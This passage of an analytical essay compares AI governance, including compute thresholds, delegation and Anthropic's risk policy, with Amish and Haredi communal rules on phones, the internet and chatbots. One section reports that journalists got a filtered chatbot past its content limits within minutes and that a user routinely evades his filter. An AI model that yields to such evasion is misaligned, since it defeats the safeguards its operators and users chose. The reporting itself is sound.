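Better algorithms cause a similar problem. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, an ability that took 10^25 operations to train would take about an eighth as many two years later.

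California's law closes part of the gap by counting the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it does not cover what happens at run time. Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous models, along with many harmless ones. Testing models' abilities directly would be better if the tests were reliable. Regulators could still use training compute to decide which models to examine first, as long as they do not treat every model below the threshold as safe.

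Delegation helps here because the European Commission can change the compute threshold or add other indicators without reopening the whole law. Its changes take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The slow bodies therefore keep a veto, though they must understand a fairly technical proposal to use it in time.

Anthropic's threshold can also be a poor guide to danger. METR thought that the July models might already have crossed it, yet agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A model could also become dangerous without crossing the threshold, if it became very good at attacking computers while research continued at its usual pace. Anthropic has separate thresholds for some other dangers, but they cover only the dangers the company thought to include.

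### Who ends up with the power

Critics of delegation argue that real power moves to the faster body, because whoever measures, interprets and updates the limit may have more influence than whoever wrote it. Carvão and colleagues point out that an industry can capture its regulator without corruption. Companies often know more than the officials who supervise them, officials may hope to work for those companies later, and the industry can influence which questions get attention.

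The objection is stronger for company policies, because no slow body sets their limits. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting a group of trustees. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an "updated threshold" for automated AI research among the policy's recent changes. Updating a threshold may be sensible, as the trouble with training compute shows, but the embryo authority could not have changed its own limit. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a case for safety and whether that case was good enough.

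Supporters of delegation reply that reviews and expiry dates return power to the slow body. An expiry date protects the public better when it ends a permission or an agency's special powers than when it ends a safeguard. When a research licence runs out in the UK, the laboratory must stop unless the authority renews it, so the researchers have a strong reason to provide evidence. If a restriction on AI companies had an expiry date, the companies would gain from any delay by Congress in renewing it.

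American surveillance law is a mixed precedent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Patriot Act gave investigators sixteen new or wider powers that were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. It also repeatedly renewed a power to demand business records, which the government was secretly using to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

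The expiry date forced a vote each time, but it changed the outcome only after the public knew what the vote was about. A legislature reviewing Anthropic's threshold would face the same lack of information, because parts of METR's assessment are redacted. Legislators can demand documents that a voluntary evaluator cannot, and they would probably have to use that power before they could learn much from a scheduled review.

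## Whether communal rules control use: the Amish

Amish congregations can review their rules more easily than Congress could review secret surveillance, because members live close together, worship in one another's homes and can see most of what their neighbours own. The Amish, a Christian group descended from the Anabaptists, have decided together which machines to allow since the early twentieth century, so there is a long record of how well a slow community can control the use of technology.

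### How a congregation decides

An Amish congregation, or church district, generally has 20 to 40 households, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). A bishop, two ministers and a deacon usually lead it. To choose a minister, members nominate men from among themselves, and each candidate picks a hymnbook. The man whose book contains a slip of paper with a Bible verse becomes a minister for life. He gets no seminary training and no salary, so he keeps farming or running a business under the rules he helps make.

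No national office can overrule a district, though districts try to stay on good terms with their neighbours. Each district has its own Ordnung, which members learn mainly by living under it. They affirm it twice a year, before the spring and autumn communion services, according to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*. Baptised men and women have an equal vote. The historian Steven Nolt writes in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015) that the bishop cannot decide alone, but manages the agenda and can delay a vote on something new or ignore it while it spreads. If members cannot agree, they may postpone communion, which puts pressure on everybody to settle the dispute.

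New tools often arrive before there is any rule about them. Jameson Wetmore, an engineer turned social researcher at Arizona State University, gave Quartz the example of a man who swaps his axe for a chainsaw. His neighbours may disapprove, but no rule forbids it. At the next six-monthly meeting, people discuss whether they want chainsaws and can consider how things have gone for the man who has one. Donald Kraybill, a leading scholar of the Amish, describes a similar process in NPR's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful*, in which members try things out and leaders rule on them later. Nolt writes that people may push a boundary for months or years before the church asks them to pull back. The Amish therefore often judge a tool they have already seen in use, whereas Boyd's amistics would have a community choose its tools in advance.

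The Amish judge a tool more by its effect on the group than by how it works. One minister said they ask how inventions "will affect us as a people, as a community, as a church", according to Peaceful Societies, a website that summarises Wetmore's research. They may object to a tool because it encourages pride, draws people away from home or lets them manage without their neighbours. In *Amish Workarounds*, Lindsay Ems (2014) adds that the Amish ask whether a technology would give corporations and governments a way into the community.

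Whether a tool is allowed also depends on where people will use it. The rules are strictest in schools, then in homes, and get looser in barns, workshops and distant building sites. Many workshops run their machines on compressed air from a diesel engine, and one minister remarked that nobody had yet worked out how to run a television that way.

Wetmore's account of new milk-safety rules in the 1960s and 1970s shows how congregations rank their aims. The rules required dairy farmers to chill their milk and deliver it every day. Some Amish communities stopped selling milk and made cheese. Others wanted to keep farming, so they accepted refrigeration that did not need the public electricity grid. They still refused to work on Sundays, so they persuaded wholesalers to collect the milk early on Saturday and again that night.

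People promise to obey the Ordnung when they are baptised, usually between the ages of 17 and 21. A member who breaks it can expect a private visit from church leaders, and may then have to confess before the congregation. Someone who still refuses to comply may face excommunication and shunning. Practices vary, but members commonly will not eat at the same table as a shunned person or accept a ride from them. Confession can end the shunning. Teenagers who have not been baptised have not made this promise, so in some communities they own devices that their parents are not allowed to own.

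### The telephone

Bell began telephone service in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, in 1879. After the company's key patents expired in 1893, rival companies and groups of farmers strung lines across the countryside, sometimes using barbed-wire fences, as Diane Zimmerman Umble (2003) recounts in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*. By 1900, lines had reached the county's Amish settlement, and some families put phones in their homes.

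The argument over telephones reached a crisis in 1909 and 1910. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Amish man's account of two women who gossiped about a third over a party line, a single wire that served several farms. The third woman picked up her receiver and heard them. The quarrel came before the church, and the bishops and ministers decided that people had better not have phones at all.

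The ban therefore came roughly ten years after the lines, and it helped cause a split in 1910 in which the church lost around a fifth of its members. The telephone was probably only one of the causes, because the people who left said later that their main reason was that they did not want to practise shunning. They became part of the Beachy Amish, who accept cars and grid electricity.

The Old Order Mennonites, a related group in the same county, faced the same question and compromised. Their bishop, Jonas Martin, preached against telephones and in 1905 forbade members to own shares in telephone companies. In 1907 his oldest and most conservative deacon begged him to avoid a split, and Martin agreed to ban phones only for the clergy. Umble writes that both groups were thriving almost a century later, so keeping phones out of the house may have mattered less to a group's survival than people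 thought at the time.

Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?* reports that the Lancaster ban on phones in the home has lasted since 1910. The Amish still needed to reach doctors and customers, so they borrowed their neighbours' phones. Later, probably from the 1930s, families shared a phone in a small booth or shanty away from the house. The Seattle Times' *Technology calls* (2006) reports that Amish and Mennonite families in one Maryland county had recently built at least twelve hidden booths, one of them in an old oil tank. These phones are inconvenient on purpose. Nolt found Amish shops advertising that the best time to call was between 6:30 and 7:00 in the morning, when the owner would be by an outdoor phone.

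Mobile phones were harder to keep at a distance. Amish builders started using them in the early 1990s at new housing developments that had no landlines yet. Many churches already allowed phones for business, so a mobile seemed a small step, or "okay 2.0", as one man put it. Nolt thinks much of the Amish world would gradually have accepted mobiles if they had only made calls. But the phones gained cameras, text messages and, especially after 2007, fast access to the internet, which was already taboo.

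Some communities responded by designing their own equipment. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a "black-box phone" from the early 2010s. It was an ordinary landline phone with an adapter for the mobile network, powered from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. One owner carried his in a plywood box. About 100 building crews left his settlement every day and needed to make calls. A crew could share the phone and hear each other's conversations, but nobody could text on it or carry it in a pocket. By 2015 Nolt had visited districts in three states where members had given up their mobiles for similar boxes. This acceptable substitute had arrived about twenty years after the first mobiles.

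Elsewhere, many people kept their mobile phones. Ems repeatedly met members who owned one despite their church's rule against it, and one minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. Ems sees this as a freedom to adapt tools in conversation with family and church, rather than as hypocrisy. It could also mean the rule had stopped working. Business owners in northern Indiana told Ems that mobile phones were strictly for work, but in one home Ems saw a phone charger beside a couple's bed. In CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish*, Wetmore points out that people are more tempted to break a rule when they can hide the device in a pocket.

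Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite, has sold computers without internet access to Amish and Mennonite businesses since 2004. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026), he says that some communities wanted more programs, made their own machines and "eventually drifted into the internet world". He also expects a "big split" among the Lancaster Amish over smartphones, which would come more than thirty years after builders first used mobile phones.

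Scholars disagree about how serious the threat is. Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* contrasts Ems's optimism with the view of the psychologist Charles Jantzi, who suspected in a 2017 article that social media would eventually undermine Amish values, even though the Amish had controlled many earlier technologies.

### The car

The rule on cars has been much more stable. Old Order Amish people may ride in a car but may not own one. Nolt quotes an Amish publication's explanation that cars are hardly wrong in themselves, but that "free use" of them sends family members off in all directions. Someone who has to find and pay a driver thinks more carefully about whether to make a trip, and has to rely on another person to make it. When Wetmore asked an Amish man why he did without a car, the man asked whether Wetmore knew his neighbours' names, and Wetmore did not.

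The rule still allows a good deal of travel. *Technological Prudence* (Miller, 2024) describes a Maryland farmer who hires a neighbour's van to take his family to see relatives in other states. Moses Smucker commuted by hired vehicle from Lancaster County to his food stand in Philadelphia six days a week, according to Peaceful Societies' *Amish Adopt, but Question, Modern Technology* (2017). The ban on ownership makes each trip more expensive and less convenient, but it does not limit the number of trips.

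Cars are easier to police than phones because everyone can see a car parked outside a house. The ban on cars also helps define who is Amish. Wetmore says a community that accepts cars or television is no longer Amish, whereas one that accepts telephones still is. A congregation therefore has much more to lose by relaxing the rule on cars than the rule on phones.

### ChatGPT on a flip phone

In May 2026 Erik German reported in New York Magazine that AI had reached Holmes County, Ohio, which has the highest concentration of Amish people of any American county. His article, *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), is largely about the Wengerds, an extended family with several businesses. Daniel Wengerd, a minister, had taken part in his congregation's decisions to forbid smartphones and social media but allow flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and filtered internet access.

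Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old who works for a concrete contractor, had to research an excavating machine. He had no computer at hand, and his church bans smartphones. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes how he called that number on his flip phone and asked a computer-generated voice his questions.

Congregations banned smartphones largely to keep out the internet, and flip phones seemed safer because people used them mainly to talk to each other. A chatbot that answers calls undermines this distinction without any change to the phone. Rules written for devices don't cover new services that reach people through permitted ones, including the black-box phone and the phone in the shanty. Some Amish businesses also use a service that lets them exchange emails by fax, so a chatbot that answers email could presumably reach them. Limits on training compute similarly don't cover gains made at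 run time.

In 2014, Ems anticipated this difficulty, writing that limits on a physical device may work well when it has only a few functions, but that churches might have to rely more on teaching and example as devices did more. A congregation could also ban chatbots on every device. This would cover Lewis's call, but it would be hard to enforce because neighbours who can recognise a smartphone cannot easily tell whether a man on a flip phone is talking to a supplier or a chatbot.

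The older rules still affect how people use AI. Dupré reports in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that none of German's interviewees had a smartphone, and that they went online almost entirely at work, through religious filters. John Wengerd, aged 19, said he could not lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, because at home he was riding a horse or feeding chickens. Business was the main reason for using AI. Ian Wengerd, whose metal-fabrication company has about 30 staff, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. But people also used AI in their personal lives. Daniel used ChatGPT to help him write a Valentine's note, and his wife noticed that it did not sound like him.

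Few of their neighbours had gone as far. Marcus Yoder of the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center estimated that fewer than half of the county's Amish had access to the web, and that under 10% of those had tried generative AI. That is less than 5% of all Amish in the county, or fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. These are one expert's estimates, and they may miss people who reach a chatbot by telephone. Even so, they suggest that the limits congregations had set on the internet years earlier kept most members away from AI without a new ruling.

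It is too early to know what the churches will decide about AI itself. OpenAI launched the telephone number in December 2024, so by the time German's article appeared, a congregation would have had about three chances to discuss it before communion. By comparison, Lancaster families had home telephones for up to ten years before the ban.

### Growth and retention

About 421,200 Amish people lived in North America in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. Elizabethtown College attributes the growth to large families, with five or more children on average, and to at least 85% of children joining the church as young adults. Converts contribute little to the growth. Amish America's *Study* reports that the demographers Cory Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff found only 154 in nearly a century.

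The growth of the Amish population is weak evidence that the rules on technology work. If a couple has five children and 85% of them join the church, an average of 4.25 new members replace the two parents. If only half joined, the average would be 2.5, and the population would still grow.

Retention is a better measure, and stricter groups keep more of their children. In Ohio in 2005, the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97%, the Old Order Amish 86%, and the less conservative New Order 60%, according to figures cited in Hickey's *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* (2011). Kraybill and his co-authors found a similar pattern across the country. Under 6% leave the more traditional groups and about half leave the most progressive, according to the Associated Press' *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*.

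Congregations also differ greatly in what they allow. Nolt reported in 2015 that mobile phones had been fairly common around Shipshewana, Indiana, for at least a decade. The Swartzentruber Amish in upstate New York would not speak into any phone and asked neighbours to make calls for them.

The retention figures are consistent with strict rules holding a community together, but they do not prove it, because strict groups also tend to live in more secluded places. The national population figures also exclude groups that drive cars, such as the Beachy Amish, so a congregation that gives up the rule on cars drops out of the count instead of appearing as a case in which the rules failed.

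### Deliberation, the cost of leaving and the neighbours

Deliberation alone cannot explain why some groups keep many more of their children as members, since strict and permissive congregations follow much the same procedure. It does help explain the details of the rules, because people who merely rejected modern life would have had no reason to invent the black-box phone.

Some observers doubt that ordinary members decide much. *The Amish, and Strategic Norms around Technology* summarises an argument by the economist David Friedman that most people go along with their bishop, but can move to another congregation if they dislike his decisions. If so, the Amish may learn more from many small groups trying different rules than from discussion.

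Drawing on earlier research, Ems recounts a 1980s dispute in northern Indiana that suggests bishops have limited power. Most members wanted kerosene refrigerators, but some church leaders objected. As Friedman would expect, many churches adopted the refrigerators anyway, and a small group who disagreed left for Michigan. One conservative bishop also lost his position.

Hickey puts more weight on how hard it is to leave. Amish children finish school after the eighth grade, at about 14, and grow up speaking a German dialect. The stricter their group, the less prepared they are for life outside it. Hickey contrasts them with the Quakers, who once had similar rules on dress and conduct but lost many of their young people in the nineteenth century. Quaker children were members from birth and never had to formally choose to join. If the Quakers expelled them later, they could often stay close to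 their old community.

Shunning explains less of the retention rate than one might expect, because the rate measures how many children join the church, and those who leave before joining are not shunned. The threat of shunning probably does more to keep adult members obedient. Limited schooling affects both groups, but Hickey concedes that nobody can isolate its effect, because there is no comparable group of Amish people who went to high school.

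Contact with the outside economy does not always lead people to leave the Amish church. Greksa (2002) found that most Amish men in Geauga, Ohio, had moved into wage labour without any increase in the share of children leaving the church, although the same change had coincided with more departures in Lancaster. Still, if members comply largely because they would lose so much by leaving, a school or town that copied only the Amish meetings would probably get much weaker compliance.

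The Amish also rely on neighbours who own technology that Amish rules forbid. Besides hiring drivers, the business owners Ems interviewed paid non-Amish people to build their websites and do their online banking. Nolt notes that a non-Amish partner may take a 51% stake in a company, which can then operate well outside the Ordnung. The Amish partner gives up control. These arrangements make the rules much easier to live with, but they depend on somebody nearby having the technology.

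The Amish get information as well as services from their neighbours. Wetmore says that they "use us as an experiment", watching what a technology does to other people before deciding whether they want it. Waiting is unusually valuable to them because they learn about the dangers without taking the first risks. They also use modern hospitals when they are seriously ill, and so benefit from treatments that other people took risks to develop. A whole country could benefit in these ways only if other countries took the risks first.

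## Whether communal rules control use: Haredi Jews, the internet and AI

Haredi Jews cannot avoid a technology as easily as the Amish can, because most of them live in cities and many work in offices where they need a computer. Israel has about 1.28 million Haredim, according to JNS's *First survey of ultra-Orthodox society post-COVID finds challenges remain*, and most of the others live in the United States. They belong to many separate communities, and no single authority can make a rule for all of them. Each Hasidic group follows its own rebbe, or leader, and "Lithuanian" Haredim look to the heads of their yeshivas, the academies where men study the Talmud.

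### From a ban to a filter

In May 2012, almost twenty years after the web opened to the public, some 40,000 Haredi men filled Citi Field, the New York Mets' stadium, to hear rabbis condemn the internet. The original aim was a total ban, according to Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* The anthropologist Ayala Fader told Keene that the leaders "quickly realized that couldn't be" and accepted filters as a compromise.

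If rabbis had managed to ban the internet completely, they would have cut off some of the money that keeps Haredi men in the yeshiva. Many men study the Talmud well into adulthood while their wives support the family. JNS reports that 80% of Haredi women in Israel are in the workforce, but that only 53.5% of Haredi men had jobs in 2022. Keene notes that online retail suits Haredim particularly well because men can trade anonymously and women can work from home.

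Filtering companies decide which websites to block, so the rabbis don't have to rule on every new site. Customers choose how strict a filter they want, and the strictest may allow little more than email and government sites. But the rabbis depend on these companies, and customers may leave a company if its filter gets in the way of their work.

Many Haredim seem to want their filters. The Israel Internet Association's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022) describes a telephone survey of 795 Haredim. About half of those with filters used NetFree, reputedly the strictest service, and the vast majority had no interest in unblocking anything.

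### Kosher phones

A basic kosher phone makes calls but has no web browser. In Israel, a committee of rabbis also decides which numbers these phones can reach, as Israel National News explains. Under agreements with the committee, mobile companies sell kosher lines with distinctive prefixes and block the numbers it objects to. The block works on every kosher line, whichever phone the customer buys. A school can also tell from the prefix whether a family's line is kosher.

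The United States has no equivalent, probably because American Haredim have much less bargaining power. Wrobel's *Internet Use Among Haredi Jews in Israel More Than Doubled Since 2008* reports that Haredim make up about 13% of Israel's population. An Israeli phone company that refused to cooperate could therefore lose many customers. In the United States, Haredim are well under 1% of the population, and no committee negotiates for all of them, so American communities have to block numbers on each model of phone or on each school's lines.

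Hundreds of thousands of Israeli Haredim still use basic phones, according to JNS's *Ultra-Orthodox using basic cell phones miss missiles alerts*. These phones cannot go online, so their users miss the early warnings of incoming Iranian missiles. The communal rule against internet access has held for these people, but it has exposed them to a danger that nobody considered when rabbis first worried about websites.

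### How many Haredim are online

The Israel Democracy Institute publishes an annual report on Haredi society, based on data from the national statistics bureau and government ministries. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Two Thirds of Ultra-Orthodox Are Online* summarises the sixth report, and JNS covers the seventh. Together with the Israel Internet Association's survey, they give these figures for Israel:

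| Source | What it counted | Share of Haredim |
|---|---|---|
| Israel Democracy Institute, sixth report | People who used the internet in 2008 | 28% |
| Israel Democracy Institute, sixth report | People who used the internet in 2020 | 64% |
| Israel Democracy Institute, seventh report | People who regularly used the internet | 66% |
| Israel Internet Association, 2022 | People who used the internet in their daily lives | About 80% |

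A random sample of 795 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the last two figures. But the surveys used different methods and wording, which may explain some of the gap, so the figures do not show a sudden jump. The association's figure includes people who went online at work, at paid internet points or at terminals in synagogues, and some of them might not call themselves regular users.

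Stigma may have lowered all of these figures, since people who believe they should stay offline may not tell a stranger that they use the internet. Some of the growth since 2008 could therefore come from people answering more honestly. Even so, most Haredi adults were online before ChatGPT existed.

In 2020, 13% of Haredi children and teenagers used the internet, compared with 75% of other Jewish Israelis of the same age. That made them about a sixth as likely to be online, whereas Haredi adults were about two-thirds as likely as other Jewish adults. Parents may not know everything their children do, but a gap this large is hard to explain by ignorance alone. Among Haredi parents, 88% limited their children's access, compared with 57% of other Jewish parents.

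Haredi adults also used the internet differently. Among those online, 88% used email, 62% used digital banking and 58% worked online, but only 10% played games. Wrobel reports that 46% of Haredim used WhatsApp, compared with 97% of other Israeli Jews. The rabbis had failed to keep adults off the internet, but many Haredim still treated it as something for work and errands. A minority were more relaxed, and about half of Haredi internet users were on social networks.

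### Enforcement by reputation

Haredi rabbis, like Amish bishops, have no police, but they can rely partly on their members' shared values, as Neriya-Ben Shahar (2017) explains in *Negotiating agency*. She gave questionnaires to 40 Old Order Amish women in Lancaster County and 42 Haredi women in Israel. Eight of the Amish women (20%) and 21 of the Haredi women (50%) had ever used the internet, but all except three of the 82 said that browsing did not fit their community's values.

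Neriya-Ben Shahar compares doing without the internet to a currency, because the Amish and Haredi women in the study gain status from what they give up, while people in the wider society gain it from what they own and use. One Haredi woman used the internet only for work and set her computer to open only the sites she needed, knowing that she was giving up convenience and cheaper shopping. When children protested that their friends had looser rules, mothers replied that those families were Amish or Haredi in name only.

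Some women were stricter than their leaders required. Neriya-Ben Shahar asked the women whether they would choose a television, a radio or the internet if their community allowed them. About two-fifths of each group said they would choose none.

This kind of enforcement can work even when many people disobey. If half the families in a neighbourhood go online, a family that stays offline stands out more and may gain more respect. But other people have to be able to see who complies. They can see a car or recognise a kosher phone prefix, but as Neriya-Ben Shahar points out, someone can browse the internet without any visible sign.

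The study was small, and its sample of women was not random because participants recruited one another. Women from each community handed out the questionnaires, usually in people's homes. The answers were anonymous, but women who gain respect by staying offline still had a reason to underreport their use. In the Israel Internet Association's survey, 76% of respondents worried about the internet's effect on their children's values, but just 34% worried that using it could hurt marriage prospects or school admissions. This suggests that reputation is only part of the explanation, and that many parents would probably restrict the internet even if their neighbours never found out.

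Neriya-Ben Shahar later wrote a book on the two communities, drawing on visits to Lancaster County between 2011 and 2019. Anabaptist World's *In strict sects, media pose a puzzle* praises its descriptions of daily life but calls the case for its broader relevance "reed-thin".

### The first bans on AI

Some rabbis reacted to chatbots much faster than they had to the internet. The rabbinical court of Skver, a Hasidic group based in New Square, New York, banned AI on April 27, 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The notice, signed by seventeen people, forbade any use, "even via a telephone", according to Cooper (2025) in *Hasidic approaches to AI*.

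The court could act quickly because it put AI into an existing category. It called the new service "an open internet without any filter" and concluded that the ban on unfiltered internet already covered it. A rabbi writing a responsum would have weighed that comparison against others, but the court's notice gave only the result.

Outright bans are unusual even among Hasidim. Yossi Gestetner, a marketing executive active in the community, said in The Forward's *There is no Hasidic ban on tech* that most limits on the internet are recommendations. The closest precedent he could think of was a decree against television in the 1950s.

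The comparison with the internet also suggested a way around the ban. If the problem with ChatGPT was its lack of a filter, someone could add one. Within days, Moishy Goldstein, a Chabad Hasid, launched Kosher.Chat, a filtered chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. It was supposed to avoid religious questions and refer people to Chabad websites for halakhah, but Cooper notes that it answered halakhic questions. Several similar products followed, and Cooper writes that it is unclear whether rabbis supervise them.

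Other Hasidic leaders issued warnings within about a month. Rockland Daily's *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology* lists the heads of both branches of the Satmar Hasidim and the leaders of two groups called Bobov. By 2025 some rules distinguished between users. Israel National News reports that the Karlin-Stolin Hasidim barred teenagers from using AI on their own but let adults look up specific information they needed.

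### The Lakewood meetings

On January 4, 2026, leaders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas met in Lakewood, New Jersey, at the invitation of Rabbi Elya Ber Wachtfogel. They had learned that people could reach AI services by calling or texting ordinary phone numbers. The rabbinic committee in Israel could tell the phone companies to block such numbers, but the American leaders had nobody they could ask to do this.

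The Amish had discovered the same weakness in their flip phones. The Skver court had warned about simple telephones almost three years earlier, and Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers* lists one of the court's judges among the guests. The danger was therefore known, but most of the American phones still could not block it.

The rabbis' objections had also changed. They still feared forbidden content but worried more about what talking to a machine would do to people. One told Keene that someone used to a chatbot's flattery would struggle with ordinary friction at home. Others worried about *ameilut*, the hard work of studying the Torah. They consider that work holy, and a man who gets a commentary for his Sabbath table from a machine has skipped it. Koppel has a similar worry about people who ask a machine for rulings.

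A filter can remove forbidden content, which is how Kosher.Chat addressed the complaint of 2023. But filtering does not address the objections the rabbis raised in 2026, because a carefully filtered chatbot may still replace a conversation between husband and wife or write the commentary.

The meeting called for a day of prayer and fasting, with a half-day fast for people who could not manage a full one. Schools and yeshivas were to use the day to speak about AI and set firm limits. The rabbis also wanted communities to promote phones and phone lines that block AI. At a second meeting that Thursday, Rabbi Malkiel Kotler, who heads Lakewood's largest yeshiva, said that Torah study produced by AI would not merit the usual blessing. No date had been set for the fast, according to The Yeshiva World's *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva*.

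The fast may never have taken place. In October, *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) mentioned the rabbis' plan for it but did not describe it happening. Byron also notes that some groups mocked the rabbis' decisions, which did not bind all Haredim. Readers of The Yeshiva World were divided. One suggested that the rabbis show they were serious by refusing donations from businesses that use AI.

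### Ger and Satmar

The next month, senior rabbis of Ger (also spelled Gur), a large Hasidic group based in Israel, issued a letter with a different kind of rule. They forbade any dialogue with AI on any device, even for work or automated customer service, but allowed supervised use of some tools that only produce an output, such as an image. Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the letter on February 21.

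A ban on dialogue covers a flip phone as well as a computer, so it avoids the main weakness of rules about devices. It also fits the newer worry about dependence, because people are more likely to confide in a chatbot than in an image generator. But it is hard to apply, because a customer on the phone may not know that the voice belongs to a machine, and many image tools take instructions through a chat. The Ger rabbis were also asking for more than the internet compromise required, since that compromise accommodated people's jobs.

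In late May 2026, Rabbi Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one branch of Satmar, gave an emergency address that all its institutions broadcast live. He had warned against AI in 2023. Now he said that people could reach it in a moment from any phone in the home, including a kosher one. Families could refuse to bring computers, videos or smartphones into the house, but with AI "there is no such solution," he said, according to Israel National News.

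He told followers to report anyone they knew with a connection to AI to the institution that person attended. Neighbours can no longer see a forbidden device, so he was trying to rely on people who knew about the use to report it. Reporting may deter some use, but it could also teach people to keep quiet about it, leaving parents and teachers knowing even less.

### Use in spite of the rulings

Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University ran an informal survey in 2025 in which 94% of the ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week. Two-thirds asked it questions about halakhah. The 94% figure is one of the least reliable on Haredi use of AI. NEWSru.co.il, which reports the results, does not give the number of respondents or say how Tsuria found them.

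People who use AI may be much more willing to answer questions about it, and people without internet access may never see the survey. Suppose that only half of American Haredim used AI every week. The survey would still show 94% if users were about sixteen times as likely as non-users to take part, which could easily happen if it spread online. The result would also be too high if many respondents came from Chabad, which has long used the internet for outreach. The survey shows that some Haredim use AI regularly, but it does not establish how many.

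Rabbi Binyamin Chuta, an Israeli authority on halakhah, strongly opposes AI, yet two of his daughters, a graphic designer and an accountant, use it at work. He told Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, that such use was already widespread. David, a 32-year-old from a very conservative Lithuanian community, said that almost everyone there was online, usually with a filter, and that everyone consulted ChatGPT. He recalled a leading rabbi telling a recent meeting that they could no longer talk about banning the internet, only about how much of it to allow.

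Filtering companies have struggled to keep up with AI. Nechemia Gottlieb, founder of the Technology Awareness Group (TAG), which filters devices for Haredim, admitted that nobody could yet control AI effectively. He regards it as a spiritual test from God. Baruch Kahana, who has worked on people's devices for ten years, said a customer in Brooklyn had asked him to remove the AI assistant from WhatsApp, the first such request he had received. The lack of earlier requests might mean that few people minded the assistant or that few had noticed it.

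Spiriton's investigation for Shomrim, an Israeli news organisation, shows why filters work less well on AI. Reporters tried a computer with the strictest level of filtering at a public centre in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city. That level had once allowed only email and government websites. The computer's AI model resisted forbidden subjects at first, but within minutes it was discussing sexuality, atheism and military service in ways that Haredi rabbis would reject.

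An ordinary filter can check a web address against a list, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so no list can cover everything it might say. The filtering company therefore gives the model instructions about what to avoid, and models do not follow such instructions reliably. The reporters tested only one computer and, unlike many users, were trying to get past its limits. But David said he could also always find a way around his filter's block on questions about halakhah.

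Stricter filters can backfire. Several of David's friends removed their strict filters because the limits on AI made it useless for their jobs. They may have wanted only a better work tool, but they also lost the filters' protection on the rest of the internet.

Chuta is more worried about authority than about forbidden content. A chatbot may tell someone that one rabbi permits something and another forbids it, and Chuta expects people to pick the easier answer. He would never offer a follower that choice. In Koppel's account, communities gradually choose between competing rulings by living with them. If individuals chose privately, a community would be much less likely to settle on a shared practice.

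### What the rules could still reach

The Lakewood rabbis' practical proposals did better than their fast. By February 20, less than seven weeks after the first meeting, several kosher phone brands had blocked AI chatbots or promised to do so soon, according to Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a newsletter for Haredi educators. The newsletter advised yeshivas to block the best-known chatbot numbers on their own phone lines. People could always set up new numbers, but the newsletter predicted that blocking a short list would stop most of the use.

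The Satmar Rebbe said three months later that even kosher phones could reach AI, so the blocks were either not widespread enough or not effective enough. Still, a rabbinic meeting had led to a technical change within weeks. A phone company or school can apply a block to everyone at once, while a ban on conversation relies on each person to obey it in private.

The evidence that communal rules control use is strongest for children, because parents can decide whether a home has a computer and schools can set conditions for admission. Nobody has comparable control over an adult who needs AI at work. Keene told Byron that it does not matter how strict a rabbi is if nobody follows his rules. The history of the internet suggests that AI bans will probably turn into rules about filters, permitted purposes and users' ages, as they already have for the Karlin-Stolin Hasidim.

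But the earlier compromise assumed that people could go online for work without encountering many outside ideas. Malki, a 21-year-old who left a closed Hasidic community in Israel, told Spiriton that this changed when she began using AI. She already had internet access, but she did not dare contact the organisations that help people leave because she had grown up believing that monsters ran them. She could instead ask a chatbot about jobs, relationships and how to tell her parents.

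Hickey attributed much of Amish retention to the difficulty of leaving. Malki's account suggests that a chatbot can make leaving easier, but one woman's story can't show how many others will leave. Israel's Haredi population was still growing by about 4% a year when JNS reported on it, but growth is weak evidence of retention, as with the Amish.

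## Whether delay has cost more than haste

The Amish wait partly to see what a technology does to their neighbours. Countries have sometimes waited too, on purpose or by accident. Four well-documented cases give some idea of when waiting is worthwhile: printing in the Ottoman Empire, medicines in the United States, genetic engineering, and social media.

These four cases cannot show how often delay succeeds. People remember them because something went badly wrong or turned out unusually well, and nobody has a full list of delayed technologies to draw a fair sample from. The cases are more useful for working out how delay helps or hurts people.

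### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Many history books report that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. The first Turkish press in Istanbul opened only in 1727, more than 250 years after Gutenberg printed his Bible. If the authorities really kept printed books out for that long, it would be a striking example of the harm caution can do.

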